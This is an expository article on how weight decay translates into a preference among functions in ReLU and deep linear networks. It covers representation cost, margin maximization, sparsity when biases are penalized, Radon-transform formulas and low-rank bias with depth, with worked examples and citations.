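# Which functions weight decay favors in deep networks

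## From a penalty on weights to a preference among functions

Weight decay, a routine part of training neural networks, multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step, in addition to the usual update that improves the fit to the training data. Weights that contribute nothing to the fit therefore shrink toward zero. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which statisticians call L2 regularization. Practitioners use it mainly because it often improves accuracy on data outside the training set.

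Weight decay penalizes the weights, but people usually care about the function the network computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some incur a much larger penalty than others. A penalty on weights therefore implies a penalty on each function, namely the smallest one among the weight settings that compute it. This implied penalty depends on how many layers the network has and how they connect. The resulting preference among functions is the function-space bias of weight decay. It matters most where many functions fit the training data, because the data alone then don't determine which one training produces.

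### Networks, loss and weight decay

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases), and applies a fixed function, the activation, to every entry. The activation here is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer has no activation. With two layers of weights the network computes

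f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The depth L is the number of layers of weights, so this network has L = 2 and one hidden layer. The entries of the hidden layer are called units, or neurons, and the layer's width is the number of units. We use θ to denote all the weights and biases, and f_θ to denote the function the network computes with them.

The training loss is a single number that measures how badly f_θ fits the N training examples. If the network predicts a quantity, the loss might be the sum of squared errors. For classification, the standard choice is cross-entropy, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the right label. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

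The parameter cost of a depth-L network is the sum of its squared weights divided by L:

C(θ) = (‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²) / L,

where ‖W‖² adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. Biases are free in this convention, which Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, use for networks of any depth. The choice has consequences: Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, warn that penalizing the hidden biases would substantially change their results.

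Now let training minimize the loss plus λC(θ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty adds 2λw/L to the slope for each weight w, so a gradient step of size η becomes

w ← (1 − 2ηλ/L) · w − η · (slope of the loss in w).

The factor in front of w is weight decay. (Some popular optimizers and some kinds of layer break this equivalence, a complication for later.)

### One neuron, many prices

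The smallest case is a single neuron with one input and no bias, f(x) = v · max(0, wx). It has two weights and L = 2, so the penalty on its weights is (v² + w²)/2. Multiplying w by any positive number γ multiplies the ReLU's output by γ, since max(0, γwx) = γ · max(0, wx). Dividing v by γ cancels this change, so the pairs (v, w) and (v/γ, γw) compute the same function.

Different weights can compute the same function but have different penalties. For example, when the weights compute 16 · max(0, x), the penalty is 128.5 with v = 16 and w = 1, about 5,000 with v = 0.16 and w = 100, and 16 with v = w = 4.

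To find the cheapest setting in general, minimize

½ (v²/γ² + γ²w²)

over γ. The two terms in the bracket have the product v²w² whatever γ is, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. That happens at γ² = |v|/|w|, where both terms equal |v||w|. The minimum is therefore |v||w|.

A penalty on squared weights acts on this function as a penalty on the absolute value of its slope, so doubling the slope doubles the penalty instead of quadrupling it. The same rescaling works separately for each unit in a hidden layer. In Savarese and colleagues' version of the argument, one can fix the length of every unit's incoming weights at one and penalize the absolute values of the outgoing weights. The change from squares matters because statisticians use penalties on absolute values when they want a few active terms rather than many small ones.

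Depth also changes how strongly weight decay penalizes steep functions. A network that chains four positive weights with ReLUs in between still computes a multiple of max(0, x), and its slope is the product of the weights. Setting every weight to 2 gives a slope of 16 with a penalty, the sum of squared weights divided by the number of layers L, of (4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4. No four-layer network can reach that slope with a smaller penalty, because Ongie and Parhi prove that a network's slope never exceeds its penalty raised to the power L/2. The function max(0, x) has a penalty of 1 at either depth, so making it 16 times steeper multiplies the penalty by 16 in a two-layer network but only by 4 in a four-layer one.

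### The representation cost

The representation cost of a function f is the smallest parameter cost at which the architecture can compute it:

R(f) = the minimum of C(θ) over all θ with f_θ = f.

If no setting of the weights computes f, the cost is infinite. For the single neuron, R(f) = |v||w|.

With this definition, training with weight decay turns into a search over functions in two lines:

min over θ of [Loss(f_θ) + λC(θ)]
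= min over f of [Loss(f) + λ · (min of C(θ) over θ with f_θ = f)] = min over f of [Loss(f) + λR(f)].

The first step groups together the weight settings that compute the same function. The loss is constant within each group, so only the penalty on the weights is left to minimize, and its minimum is R(f) by definition.

R does not depend on the data. As Ongie and Parhi stress, the architecture and the penalty on the parameters determine R for every function before anyone picks a data set or a loss. Savarese and colleagues even call this representation cost "the actual inductive bias of learning". An inductive bias is whatever leads a method to one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well.

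That phrase rests on two assumptions. One is that training reaches a global minimum, a setting of the weights that no other setting improves on. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reach one in general, because a network's loss surface can have many valleys. But Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, proved that a noisy form of gradient descent finds the global minimum of the penalized loss in a polynomial number of steps for two-layer networks of infinite width. Their proof requires a smoothness condition that the ReLU doesn't meet. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points on a line with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units and very weak weight decay. Both networks reached the lowest penalty possible for a perfect fit, 4.35, but they computed visibly different functions, so more than one function can have the lowest penalty.

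The other assumption is that the network is wide enough. A narrow network may be unable to compute the function with the smallest penalty, or may need larger weights to compute it than a wider network would. The two-line argument still holds for a narrow network, but R then depends on the width as well. For one hidden layer, Ongie and Parhi show that N units suffice for N training examples if the network also has an unpenalized linear connection from input to output. For deeper networks, their bound is N² units in each hidden layer. With 50,000 examples, that is 2.5 billion units per layer, far more than networks have in practice. But the bound is only a sufficient condition, so much narrower networks may well behave the same way.

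At a fixed width, there may also be no best network. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, constructed a target that networks with two hidden layers, of four and six units, can approximate arbitrarily closely but never match exactly. When these networks are trained without a penalty to match both the values and the slopes of this target, their parameters grow without limit along every sequence of improving fits. For networks with one hidden layer, Martinet and Bungert proved that a best network exists for a broad class of training problems, and that as the weight decay shrinks to zero, the solutions approach best-fitting networks with the smallest parameter norm.

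### The same cost without a penalty

Small norm also matters without a penalty, at least in classification. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the network's answer is the sign of f(x). The margin of an example is y · f(x), which is positive when the answer is right and larger the further f(x) is from zero on the correct side. The margin on a data set is the smallest margin among its examples.

ReLU networks with L layers and no biases are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying every weight by a positive c multiplies the output by c^L. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights increases the margins and lowers the cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Scaling doesn't change the predicted classes, so the direction in which the weights grow is what matters. Dividing the margin by ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the square root of the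 sum of all squared weights, gives the normalized margin, which can be used to compare directions.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that after the loss has fallen below a threshold, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. The intuition is that each example's loss shrinks exponentially with its margin, so the examples with the smallest margins soon account for nearly all the loss that remains, and reducing the loss means raising those margins. Their theorem covers gradient descent on smooth networks and, for ReLU networks, its idealization with infinitely small steps. They also identified where the direction of the weights ends up, namely at a candidate solution of this problem:

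minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every example.

Minimizing the norm is equivalent to maximizing the normalized margin here. If a direction of the weights has normalized margin m > 0, the actual margin is m‖θ‖^L, which equals 1 when ‖θ‖² = m^(−2/L). The larger the normalized margin, the smaller the norm needed. Since ‖θ‖² is L times the parameter cost, the minimum-norm solution gives the function with the lowest representation cost R among those that classify every example with margin 1, where R is computed for networks without biases. A very weak explicit penalty also maximizes the margin. Wei and colleagues proved that as the penalty's strength goes to zero, the normalized margin at the global minimum of the penalized loss approaches the largest value the architecture allows.

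Lyu and Li's result guarantees only a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be one. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, showed that the point is a global optimum for fully connected networks with no activation function. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they found a data set on which, with positive probability over the random starting weights, training converges toward a point that isn't even a local optimum.

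Progress can also be very slow. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied two ReLU neurons trained on two points, and measured the distance from the nearest training point to where the network's answer flips. From almost every initialization that they analyze, the gap between this distance and the best possible one shrinks like 1/ln(t) after t steps, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, say from ten thousand to a hundred million. The norm also depends on the optimizer. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) show that Adam's margin is measured relative to the largest single weight instead of the sum of squares.

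So training without a penalty produces a tendency, but a weaker one than the theorem's title suggests. An explicit penalty can reduce the number of examples needed. Wei and colleagues constructed data with d coordinates, in which two coordinates determine the label and the rest are noise. The best penalized two-layer network needs a number of examples proportional to d. Very wide networks trained without a penalty from large starting weights behave like a fixed kernel method (a linear model on features that training doesn't change), which needs on the order of d² examples.

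### Intended and proxy objectives

In that construction, the low-norm solution is also the one a designer would want, because it ignores the noise. That doesn't establish whether the same holds more widely, and discussing the general case requires two more terms. The intended objective is the goal or rule designers want a model to learn. A proxy objective is a different goal or rule that scores equally well in training but diverges from the intended one elsewhere.

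Suppose a farmer teaches a new helper to pick ripe apples in an orchard where every ripe apple is red and every unripe one is green. The intended rule is "pick the ripe ones", and "pick the red ones" is a proxy. Even after a season of practice there, the farmer can't tell which rule the helper has learned. In an orchard where apples stay green when ripe, a helper who learned the intended rule would fill the baskets, but one who learned the proxy would pick nothing.

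For a network, the two rules are two functions, f and g, with the same training loss. The penalized objective then differs between them only by λ(R(f) − R(g)), so the function with the larger R can never be a global minimum. Redness need not have a smaller R than ripeness just because it sounds simpler to a person, since R depends on the sum of squared weights in a particular architecture. We therefore need to ask which of the functions that fit the training data equally well has the smallest R, and whether it is the one we want.

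## One hidden layer: the cost of bending

For networks with one hidden layer, the representation cost R has an explicit formula and measures how much a function bends. Each change of slope increases R in proportion to the size of the change, whether it is sudden or gradual.

### From squared weights to absolute values

Write a network with K hidden neurons as

f(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁·x − b₁) + … + v_K · max(0, w_K·x − b_K) + c,

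where x is a list of d inputs, w_k holds the incoming weights of neuron k, and v_k is its outgoing weight. Rescaling each neuron to its cheapest setting, as in the single-neuron case (with b_k scaled along with w_k), reduces the parameter cost to

|v₁|‖w₁‖ + … + |v_K|‖w_K‖.

With every ‖w_k‖ fixed at 1, this is the sum of the |v_k|. Statisticians call a penalty of this kind an l1 penalty.

An l1 penalty favors few active neurons because, unlike a squared penalty, it doesn't shrink when a weight is split across neurons. Suppose two neurons have the same output on the data, and their outgoing weights must add up to 2. The squared penalty is 4 if one neuron is used and 2 if both are used equally, while the l1 penalty is 2 either way. Now suppose one neuron's output is 10% larger and the combined output must stay the same. The squared penalty is smallest when both neurons are used, with weights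 of about 1.00 and 0.90. The l1 penalty is smallest when only the stronger neuron is used.

### At most one neuron per data point

The same property limits how many neurons a lowest-penalty fit needs. Suppose a network fits N data points with the lowest possible penalty and has more than N active neurons, all with incoming weights of length one. Each neuron's outputs on the data form a list of N numbers. More than N such lists can't be linearly independent, so there are coefficients c_k, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of the lists zero at every data point. Adding t · c_k to each v_k therefore doesn't change the predictions on the data.

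As long as no v_k changes sign, the cost is linear in t. Its slope must be zero, because otherwise a small step in one direction would reduce the cost, which is already minimal. We can therefore change t until some v_k reaches zero, then delete that neuron without changing the cost. Repeating this leaves at most N neurons.

A result of this kind, called a representer theorem, shows that a search over an infinite-dimensional space of functions has a solution made of finitely many simple pieces. The theorem for one-hidden-layer networks goes back to *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (2020) by Rahul Parhi and Robert Nowak, and also covers networks of infinite width. Fewer neurons are enough if the network has a skip connection, here an unpenalized linear function of the input added to the output. The linear function and the constant c have d + 1 free numbers,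 which can satisfy d + 1 of the N conditions. Parhi and Nowak therefore put the bound at N − (d + 1) in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021).

The theorem says that some cheapest fit is this small. Others may use many more neurons.

### One input: the total change of slope

With one input, an incoming weight of length one is either +1 or −1. A neuron with weight +1 is flat to the left of its kink at x = b and has slope v to the right. With weight −1 and the same kink, it has slope −v on the left and is flat on the right. In both cases the slope rises by v at the kink. If the network has a skip connection, the cheapest way to compute f therefore costs exactly the total change in its slope,

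R(f) = ∫ |f''(x)| dx,

where f'' is the second derivative. For a piecewise linear function, the integral stands for the sum of the absolute slope changes at the kinks. A finite ReLU network can't compute a smooth curve exactly, so the cost of a curve is the limit of the costs of the cheapest networks that approximate it more and more closely.

Without a skip connection, straight lines cost something too. The function f(x) = x has no kinks, but the network has to build it as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), at a cost of 2. Savarese and colleagues proved that the cost is then

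R(f) = max( ∫ |f''(x)| dx , |f'(−∞) + f'(+∞)| ),

where f'(−∞) and f'(+∞) are the slopes far to the left and far to the right. The boundary term arises because neurons with weight +1 contribute v to the slope on the far right, and neurons with weight −1 contribute −v to the slope on the far left. The two end slopes therefore add up to a sum of the v's with some signs flipped, which can't exceed the sum of the |v|'s in size. For f(x) = x the boundary term is |1 + 1| = 2. For |x| it is zero, but the slope changes from −1 to 1, so the cost is again 2.

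Joining a set of points with straight lines fits them with the smallest possible total change of slope. Between two neighboring points, the slope of any fit can't always be above or always be below that of the segment joining them, so its total change is at least the sum of the absolute differences in slope between successive segments. Savarese and colleagues proved that, with or without the skip connection, no other fit has a smaller weight-decay penalty than the straight-line fit with suitable slopes beyond the outermost points.

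### Four points, many cheapest fits

It is usually not the only one. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Joining them gives slopes of 0, 1 and 2, which a network with two neurons can compute:

max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2).

A single neuron also fits all four points:

2 · max(0, x − 1.5).

Both functions start with slope 0 and end with slope 2, so both have cost 2. The cost is also 2 for a function that is 0 up to x = 1, follows the parabola (x − 1)² from x = 1 to x = 2, and continues with slope 2. Its slope rises steadily from 0 to 2, which takes infinitely many neurons, each with a tiny outgoing weight.

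The fits that minimize the weight decay penalty agree everywhere except between x = 1 and x = 2, where the slope may rise from 0 to 2 in any way that takes the function from 0 to 1. At x = 1.5, the one-neuron fit gives 0, the parabola 0.25, and the two-neuron fit 0.5. Other minimizing fits give every value in between, so weight decay doesn't determine the prediction there.

Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues (2020), in *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data*, showed that this kind of non-uniqueness is the general case for the penalty ∫|f''|. They also derived a formula for the smallest number of kinks a minimum-penalty fit can have, and an algorithm that finds such a fit. The l1 penalty guarantees that a sparse minimum-penalty fit exists, but it doesn't favor that fit over dense ones with the same penalty. Gradient descent has no added step that selects the sparsest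 fit, which helps to explain why the networks with 20 and 100 units that Savarese and colleagues trained reached the same penalty with different functions.

### When the penalty includes the biases

So far the biases have been free. If weight decay shrinks them too, the cost of a neuron becomes |v|√(w² + b²) instead of |v||w|. With w = ±1 and a kink at x = b, that is |v|√(1 + b²), so the same bend costs more the further it is from x = 0. The ranking of the three fits changes:

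| Fit | Active neurons | Value at x = 1.5 | Cost with free biases | Cost with penalized biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 · max(0, x − 1.5) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2√(1 + 1.5²) ≈ 3.61 |
| parabola between 1 and 2 | infinitely many | 0.25 | 2 | ≈ 3.62 |
| max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65 |

The one-neuron fit now has the lowest penalty, by a small margin. All three functions have the same total bend and the same average bend position, x = 1.5, but the one-neuron fit has all of its bend at that point. The factor √(1 + x²) curves upward, so its value at x = 1.5 is lower than its average over positions spread around that point.

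Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, proved the general version for one input. With a free skip connection, the cost is

R(f) = ∫ √(1 + x²) |f''(x)| dx,

and exactly one function fits the data at the lowest cost. They also proved that this function has the fewest kinks of any exact fit, provided the data never bend the same way for too long. More precisely, when straight lines join the points, no six consecutive points may lie on a stretch that keeps bending upward or keeps bending downward. The four points above meet this condition, so the one-neuron fit is the unique cheapest fit of all and not only the best of the three in the table.

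Without the condition, the minimum-norm fit may not be the sparsest, and Boursier and Flammarion give a set of six points for which it isn't. On random data with long stretches that bend one way, for example over 35 points, they found that the two rarely coincide. The minimum-norm fit can apparently have close to 34 kinks on such a stretch, when 17 would be enough. Data from a piecewise linear function tend to satisfy the condition, but data from a smooth curve such as a parabola may not. Classification with one input doesn't require the condition. Among functions that give every example a margin of at least 1, any with the minimum norm also has the fewest kinks possible.

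Boursier and Flammarion tested whether training shows the same difference by fitting networks with 200 hidden neurons to a small data set, with and without a penalty on the biases. With the penalty, the neurons' kinks fell at just two points, the fewest possible for those data. Without it, the kinks were scattered and part of the fitted function looked smooth. But when the starting weights were small, both versions gave sparse fits. Boursier and Flammarion's explanation is that gradient descent treats biases and weights alike, so it tends to keep both small on its own.

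The preference for sparsity can also be very weak. In the example, the gap between one neuron and two is about 0.04. If we move all four points 100 units to the right, it shrinks to about 0.0000002, because √(1 + x²) is almost straight that far from zero. Since the preference depends so much on where the inputs are centered, it is not a general preference for simple functions. It is also unclear whether fewer kinks mean better predictions on new data, as Boursier and Flammarion acknowledge, because the known guarantees usually depend on the norm of the weights, not the number of neurons.

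### Many inputs

With two inputs, the graph of a single neuron looks like a sheet of paper with one straight crease running all the way across. The sheet is flat on one side of the crease and slopes on the other. With d inputs, the crease is a hyperplane, the set of points where w·x = b (a plane when d = 3). The outgoing weight sets how sharp the crease is, so the cost of a function is the total sharpness of its creases. Calculating this cost requires finding the creases that make up the function.

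Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, did this with the Radon transform, which takes a function and gives its integral over each hyperplane. CT scanners use the same mathematics. Each X-ray beam measures the total density along one line through the body, and a computer reconstructs the density at each point from many such measurements.

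The calculation starts with the Laplacian Δf, the sum of the second derivatives of f along each input. A neuron has no second derivative away from its crease, so the Laplacian at a point adds up the sharpness of all the creases through that point. This is a sum over hyperplanes through a point, and there is a known formula for recovering the individual terms from such sums. It requires d − 1 more derivatives and a Radon transform. The result is the sharpness of the crease along every hyperplane, and integrating its absolute value gives the cost:

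R(f) = γ_d · ∫ |Radon transform of (−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f|, with γ_d = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)).

Raising the Laplacian to the power (d + 1)/2 amounts to taking d + 1 derivatives. With one input, hyperplanes are single points and the formula reduces to ∫|f''|. The formula assumes a skip connection, free biases and a smooth enough function. Ongie and colleagues extend the definition to functions with corners. Without the skip connection, the cost can be higher by up to twice the length of the average gradient far from the origin.

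One consequence concerns memorization. A network could fit its training data by placing a narrow spike at each point, but Ongie and colleagues show that narrowing a bump by some factor, with its height unchanged, multiplies its cost by the same factor. For example, with three inputs, a bump of height 1 and radius ε with the profile (1 − r²)², where r is the distance from the center divided by ε, costs about 46/ε. With five inputs, a bump with that profile has infinite cost, because more inputs require more smoothness. (A smoother profile still has a finite cost.)

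Some simple shapes also have infinite cost with one hidden layer. Ongie and colleagues prove this for the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|), whose creases stop at its edges, whereas every crease of a one-hidden-layer network continues forever. A second hidden layer makes the pyramid's cost finite. So the cost doesn't rank functions by how short their formulas are.

### The contrast with kernel methods

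Kernel methods use fixed features and penalize the sum of squared weights, so spreading the weight over many features keeps the penalty small. Smoothing splines, a kernel method for one input, penalize ∫(f'')², whereas weight decay in the network penalizes ∫|f''|. If the slope changes by 1 at a steady rate over a distance h, the spline penalty is 1/h, which grows without limit as the bend gets sharper. The network's penalty is 1 for every h. A smoothing spline therefore rounds off corners that a network with weight decay can keep.

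No choice of kernel removes this difference, because the norm of any kernel method satisfies the parallelogram law, ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖². Ongie and colleagues tested the law on two neurons with outgoing weight 1 and different creases through the origin. The network's norm is 1 for each neuron and 2 for both their sum and their difference, so the left side is 4 + 4 = 8 and the right side is 2 + 2 = 4.

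With many inputs, the difference affects which functions have a finite penalty. The standard kernels penalize roughness equally in all directions, so a function isn't penalized less for varying in only one. With the network, it is. Parhi and Nowak compare the network's penalty with a kernel-type norm that requires d + 1 derivatives in every direction, where d is the number of inputs. Any function for which this norm is finite also has a finite network penalty on a bounded region. But so does g(w·x), a function that varies only along the direction w, even if g has just two derivatives. With ten inputs, the kernel-type norm would require eleven.

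The set of functions with finite cost has several names. One is the variation space of ReLU neurons, which consists of all weighted combinations of neurons, possibly infinite, in which the absolute values of the weights have a finite sum. Parhi and Nowak proved that on a ball this is the same set as the one defined through the Radon transform. Some authors call the set a Barron space, after Andrew Barron's work on shallow networks in the 1990s, but Ongie and Parhi point out that Barron defined a different class, through a condition on how much of each frequency a function contains. Such classes are now called spectral Barron spaces, and the one that corresponds to ReLU networks is smaller than the variation space.

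The lower network cost of functions that bend in few directions affects how much data learning takes. Suppose the true function has bounded network cost and we observe it at N points with random noise. Parhi and Nowak prove that if we fit a network by minimizing the error on the data plus a suitably weighted penalty on this cost, the average squared error shrinks like N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that the worst-case error can't shrink faster than N^(−3/(d+3)) for any method whose predictions are linear in the observed values, including kernel methods. At these rates, with ten inputs, reducing the error tenfold takes about 59 times as much data for the network and about 21,500 times as much for a kernel method.

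These rates assume that training finds a global minimum and leave out constants that depend on d. The comparison is also set up to favor networks, since the true function comes from the set that suits them. Follain and Bach (2024), in *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation*, note that kernel ridge regression also avoids the penalty for many inputs when the true function belongs to the kernel's own space. Outside that space, it doesn't benefit when only a few directions in the data matter, because its features are fixed in advance. One-hidden-layer networks do benefit, and their error rates can depend on the number of relevant directions instead of the number of inputs, as in Wei and colleagues' example, where two coordinates determine the label and the rest are noise.

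A one-hidden-layer network can therefore often use a small weight norm to represent a function that varies in few directions, but another function that fits the data may need an even smaller norm. When the labels are parity (whether an input contains an odd number of ones), the fit with the smallest norm varies in many directions, even though a function of a single direction also fits.

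## Deep linear networks: depth turns the penalty into a preference for low rank

With one hidden layer, weight decay penalizes a function for how much it bends. The effect of adding more layers is easiest to see in a network without ReLUs, because its representation cost has an exact formula at every depth. Such a network, called a deep linear network, computes

f(x) = W_L ··· W₂W₁x = Ax,

where A is the product of the weight matrices. (We leave out the biases, which only add a constant.) A single matrix could compute the same function, so extra layers don't add any new functions. They only change what each function costs.

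### Singular values and rank

Multiplying by A turns the unit sphere of inputs into an ellipsoid, which may be flat in some directions. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Any matrix can be written as A = UΣVᵀ, where Vᵀ rotates the input, Σ scales each coordinate by one singular value, and U rotates the result. (The rotations may include reflections.) Since rotations don't change lengths, the sum of A's squared entries equals the sum of its squared singular values.

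The rank of A is the number of its nonzero singular values. For example, suppose a table lists how much each viewer likes each film, and every rating is the viewer's taste for action multiplied by the amount of action in the film. The table has rank one, however large it is. If each rating is instead the sum of two such products, for two independent tastes, the table has rank two. A matrix of rank k can be written as a map into k dimensions followed by a map out of them.

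### The cost of a product of L matrices

The representation cost of A in a linear network with L layers is

R(A) = σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …,

provided every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, proved this for the sum of squared weights, which is L times larger. Ongie and Parhi trace the formula to earlier work on matrix factorization.

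The exponent 2/L comes from the case of a single positive number a written as a product of L numbers. As with the two weights of a single neuron, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Each is then a^(1/L), and the average of their squares is a^(2/L). For a matrix A = UΣVᵀ, each singular value σᵢ can be split across the layers in the same way. If the first layer is Σ^(1/L)Vᵀ, the last is UΣ^(1/L), and every layer in between is Σ^(1/L), their product is A. The squared entries of each layer add up to the sum of the σᵢ^(2/L), so the penalty, averaged over the layers, is also that sum.

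It remains to show that no other factorization is cheaper. With two layers, W₂W₁ = UΣVᵀ implies that the singular values add up to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (UᵀW₂)(W₁V). The trace of a product of two matrices is a dot product of their entries, so it can't exceed the product of their lengths:

σ₁ + σ₂ + … ≤ ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²)/2.

For more layers, the first step requires a generalization of Hölder's inequality, which Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, suspect underlies many results of this kind. It gives

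(σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)^(L/2) ≤ ‖W₁‖ ··· ‖W_L‖.

Raising both sides to the power 2/L turns the left side into R(A) and the right side into the geometric mean of the squared norms. This geometric mean is at most the average of the squared norms, which is the parameter cost.

In the factorization with the smallest penalty, all layers have the same nonzero singular values, and the output directions of each layer match the input directions of the next. Weight decay moves the network toward this balance during training. *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues, 2020) explains that without weight decay, very small gradient steps do not change the mismatch WᵀW − W′W′ᵀ between a layer W and the layer W′ before it. With weight decay, the mismatch shrinks exponentially, according to *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023).

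### What depth changes

At L = 2, the penalty is the sum of the singular values, or nuclear norm, which is the standard convex substitute for rank. The same penalty appears wherever a model multiplies two weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, as in attention layers and LoRA adapters (fine-tuning updates written as a product of two thin matrices). For larger L, the penalty is a power of the Schatten-(2/L) quasi-norm, which is (Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/L))^(L/2), where the σᵢ are the singular values.

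Depth increases the penalty on singular values below 1 and reduces it on those above 1. The penalty on a singular value of 0.01 is 0.01 with two layers, 0.1 with four and about 0.4 with ten. For a singular value of 100, the penalties at those depths are 100, 10 and about 2.5. As L grows without limit, σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every positive σ, so the total penalty approaches the rank. In a very deep linear network, strengthening an existing direction therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, while each additional direction adds about 1.

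### Completing a two-by-two matrix

Matrix completion is the task of filling in a matrix when only some of its entries are known, for example predicting how viewers would rate films they haven't seen. The known entries don't determine the rest, so the result depends on which completion the method favors. Suppose we know that both diagonal entries are 1, and the other two have the same unknown value x:

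A = [1, x; x, 1].

This matrix multiplies the direction (1, 1) by 1 + x and the direction (1, −1) by 1 − x. For x between −1 and 1, these factors are its singular values, and the penalty is (1 + x)^(2/L) + (1 − x)^(2/L).

| Layers L | x = 0 (rank two) | x = ±0.5 (rank two) | x = ±1 (rank one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.93 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.15 |
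| limit | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With a single layer, the penalty is lowest at x = 0, where the missing entries are smallest. With two layers, the penalty is exactly 2 for every x from −1 to 1, so weight decay doesn't determine the missing entries. With three or more, the penalty is lowest at the two rank-one completions, x = 1 and x = −1. It is the same for both, so weight decay favors rank one but doesn't determine the sign of the missing entries.

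Letting the two unknown entries differ doesn't lower the minimum penalty. The singular values of any matrix add up to at least its trace, which is 2 here, and for L ≥ 2 the sum of the σᵢ^(2/L) is at least (σ₁ + σ₂)^(2/L). The penalty is therefore at least 2^(2/L) for every completion, and for L > 2 only x = ±1 reaches that value.

The example also shows why the cost isn't convex for L > 2. If it were convex, the cost of the average of two matrices would never exceed the average of their costs. But averaging the completions with x = 1 and x = −1 gives the completion with x = 0, which costs 2 at L = 4, while the other two cost 1.41 each.

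### Low rank without weight decay

Gradient descent on deep linear networks tends toward low rank even without a penalty, if the starting weights are small. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) reported that three- and four-layer factorizations recovered 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 from a subset of their entries more accurately than two-layer factorizations did.

In *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022) trained about 3,000 times at each of several depths on a problem close to the one above, with diagonal entries 0.587 and 1.447 and the other two free to differ from each other. The results clustered near the rank-one completions, most densely where the two missing entries have equal size, and more so at greater depth. Among rank-one completions, those with missing entries of equal size also have the lowest representation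 cost. But Cohen and colleagues attribute the clustering to the volume of matrix space near each completion, measured in a geometry that the layers induce, rather than to this cost. The review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) likewise concludes that the bias of unpenalized training may not correspond to any norm or quasi-norm, and describes it as a heuristic for minimizing rank.

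The mechanism depends on which weights the known entries share. With two layers, the top left entry of W₂W₁ depends only on the first row of W₂ and the first column of W₁, while the bottom right entry depends only on the second row and the second column, so gradient descent fits the two entries independently. A third layer adds a matrix in the middle that affects both. Shin and Yun (2026) prove in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion* that with three or more layers, training always couples such separate blocks unless the weights start out diagonal. They identify this coupling as a key reason depth leads to low rank.

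### Local minima of different rank

The formula for R(A) tells us which solutions are cheapest, but not whether training finds them. Beyond two layers, it can get stuck. Suppose the network has to learn a single singular value of 1, and each of its L layers currently has the singular value s in that direction. The squared error plus the penalty is

(s^L − 1)² + λs².

With two layers this equals 1 − (2 − λ)s² + s⁴, which falls as s moves away from zero if λ is below 2. With four layers it equals 1 + λs² − 2s⁴ + s⁸. Near zero the λs² term dominates, so s = 0 is a local minimum however weak the penalty is. With λ = 0.1, if s starts below about 0.16, gradient descent shrinks it to zero and the network never learns the direction.

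The same can happen separately for each singular value, so there are local minima of different ranks. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out every case for a network trained to match a whole matrix. With two layers, every point where the gradient is zero is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, where the loss curves downward in some direction. Gradient descent almost always escapes strict saddles. With three or more layers, there can be local minima in which the network has learned the largest few singular values and left the rest at zero. If it has learned a smaller singular value but not a larger one, the point is a saddle.

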